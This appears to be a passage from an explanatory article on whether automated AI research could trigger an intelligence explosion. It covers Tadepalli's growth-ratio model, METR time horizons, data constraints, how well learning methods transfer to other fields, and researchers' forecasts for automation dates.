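If AI can do only half the tasks, making it ten times as efficient adds little, because people can't keep up with the other half. No amount of computation would raise output above 5.9. Increasing the share of tasks AI can do from half to nine-tenths, without adding labour, helps more, but output then stops at 11, the most that the available labour can support.

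The model also assumes that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. An explosion therefore needs both quantities to grow fast enough to compensate. Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as ratios that must exceed 1.

For efficiency, the ratio is the yearly growth of efficiency divided by the yearly growth of research labour:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Both rates are natural logarithms, so efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research labour about 2.4-fold. At those rates, doubling the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the next round.

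Nobody has a full list of research tasks and which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizons. These measure how long a task takes a skilled person if a model has an even chance of completing it. They have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software, and estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The ratio is

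(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

where 1.93 is the yearly growth of the time horizon and 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rarer. The factor 1 − 0.61 in the denominator reflects how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back the rest.

Both central estimates exceed 1, but the inputs are very uncertain. Tadepalli therefore ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Efficiency alone grew too slowly in 37 per cent, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the existing evidence and on data from a period when people did most of the research.

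The rate of efficiency progress is the main source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. The fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced no explosions, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth produced one. Researchers' estimates of the actual rate still differ by a factor of ten.

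The model leaves out sample efficiency, which could affect both conditions. Tadepalli assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. But an expert might choose between two research proposals in less than an hour, and an AI that can do other hour-long tasks might still choose badly. If AI still can't do part of research because it depends on judgement that people acquire from a few cases, longer time horizons will overstate how much AI can automate.

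A shortage of good data could also push the efficiency ratio below 1. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared text collections and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the gain came from better filtering and better synthetic text. Patel finds this encouraging, because AI researchers can do this work without being experts in anything else. But filtering can only select the best of what a collection already contains. If a tenth of past efficiency growth came from such sources and they ran out, Tadepalli's central ratio would fall to

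1.07 × 0.9 ≈ 0.96

A smaller gain from each doubling of research is a worse handicap than the one Forethought describes, which makes every stage take longer but leaves the acceleration in place. In Tadepalli's model, the smaller gain can end the acceleration, though the model is so close to the threshold that a small improvement elsewhere could restore it. Tadepalli also leaves out the computation needed for experiments and for training new models, so an explosion could fail even when both of his conditions hold.

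### From AI research to other work

An AI system that is excellent at AI research might be a poor lawyer, because laboratories would have trained it on research. Forethought answers that a learning algorithm usually transfers to new fields much better than a trained network does. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both. Researchers developed the transformer for text and then used it for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting and gathering, but people now use it to study string theory.

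The automated researchers would need to find a method that learns law from about as many cases as a law student sees, but they would not need to master law themselves. Forethought suggests developing such a method on mathematics and programming, then checking whether it also works for accounting software, government computer systems and the online game *World of Warcraft*. If it does, it will probably work in real offices too.

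The examples favour methods that spread. Many learning methods work well only where their assumptions hold. AlphaZero, for example, needs exact rules and a clear winner. Techniques that let programs master Atari games in two hours of play have so far had little influence on how developers train language models. But Forethought's proposed tests could expose these failures, and developers would have a strong incentive to keep looking for a method that passed.

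Even a perfect learning method needs data, so Reed's argument about missing data still has some force, though a learner as efficient as a person needs only the data that a person would. Part of the remaining delay is waiting for results. If a hundred copies of a model worked as therapists and pooled their experience, they would still have to wait to find out which patients had recovered. Forethought nevertheless guesses that in competitive industries AI could learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

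Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, expects less to change. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks models will become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in kind. *State of play of AI progress*, an older post on his site Interconnects, gives a reason for doubt about other fields, since AI improves mainly in the areas researchers concentrate on and only sometimes elsewhere.

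Patel grants that progress is narrow in this sense, since GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. Yet it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did, and he expects automated research to produce a comparable advance in one year. His comparison shows that many narrow improvements can add up to a broad one. But people chose which fields to target and often paid experts to supply the data. Automated researchers would have to find a substitute for that work or keep paying for it.

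The forecasts differ partly because some concern only the first step of the plan. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives a 60 per cent or higher chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published in November by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil gave around 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.
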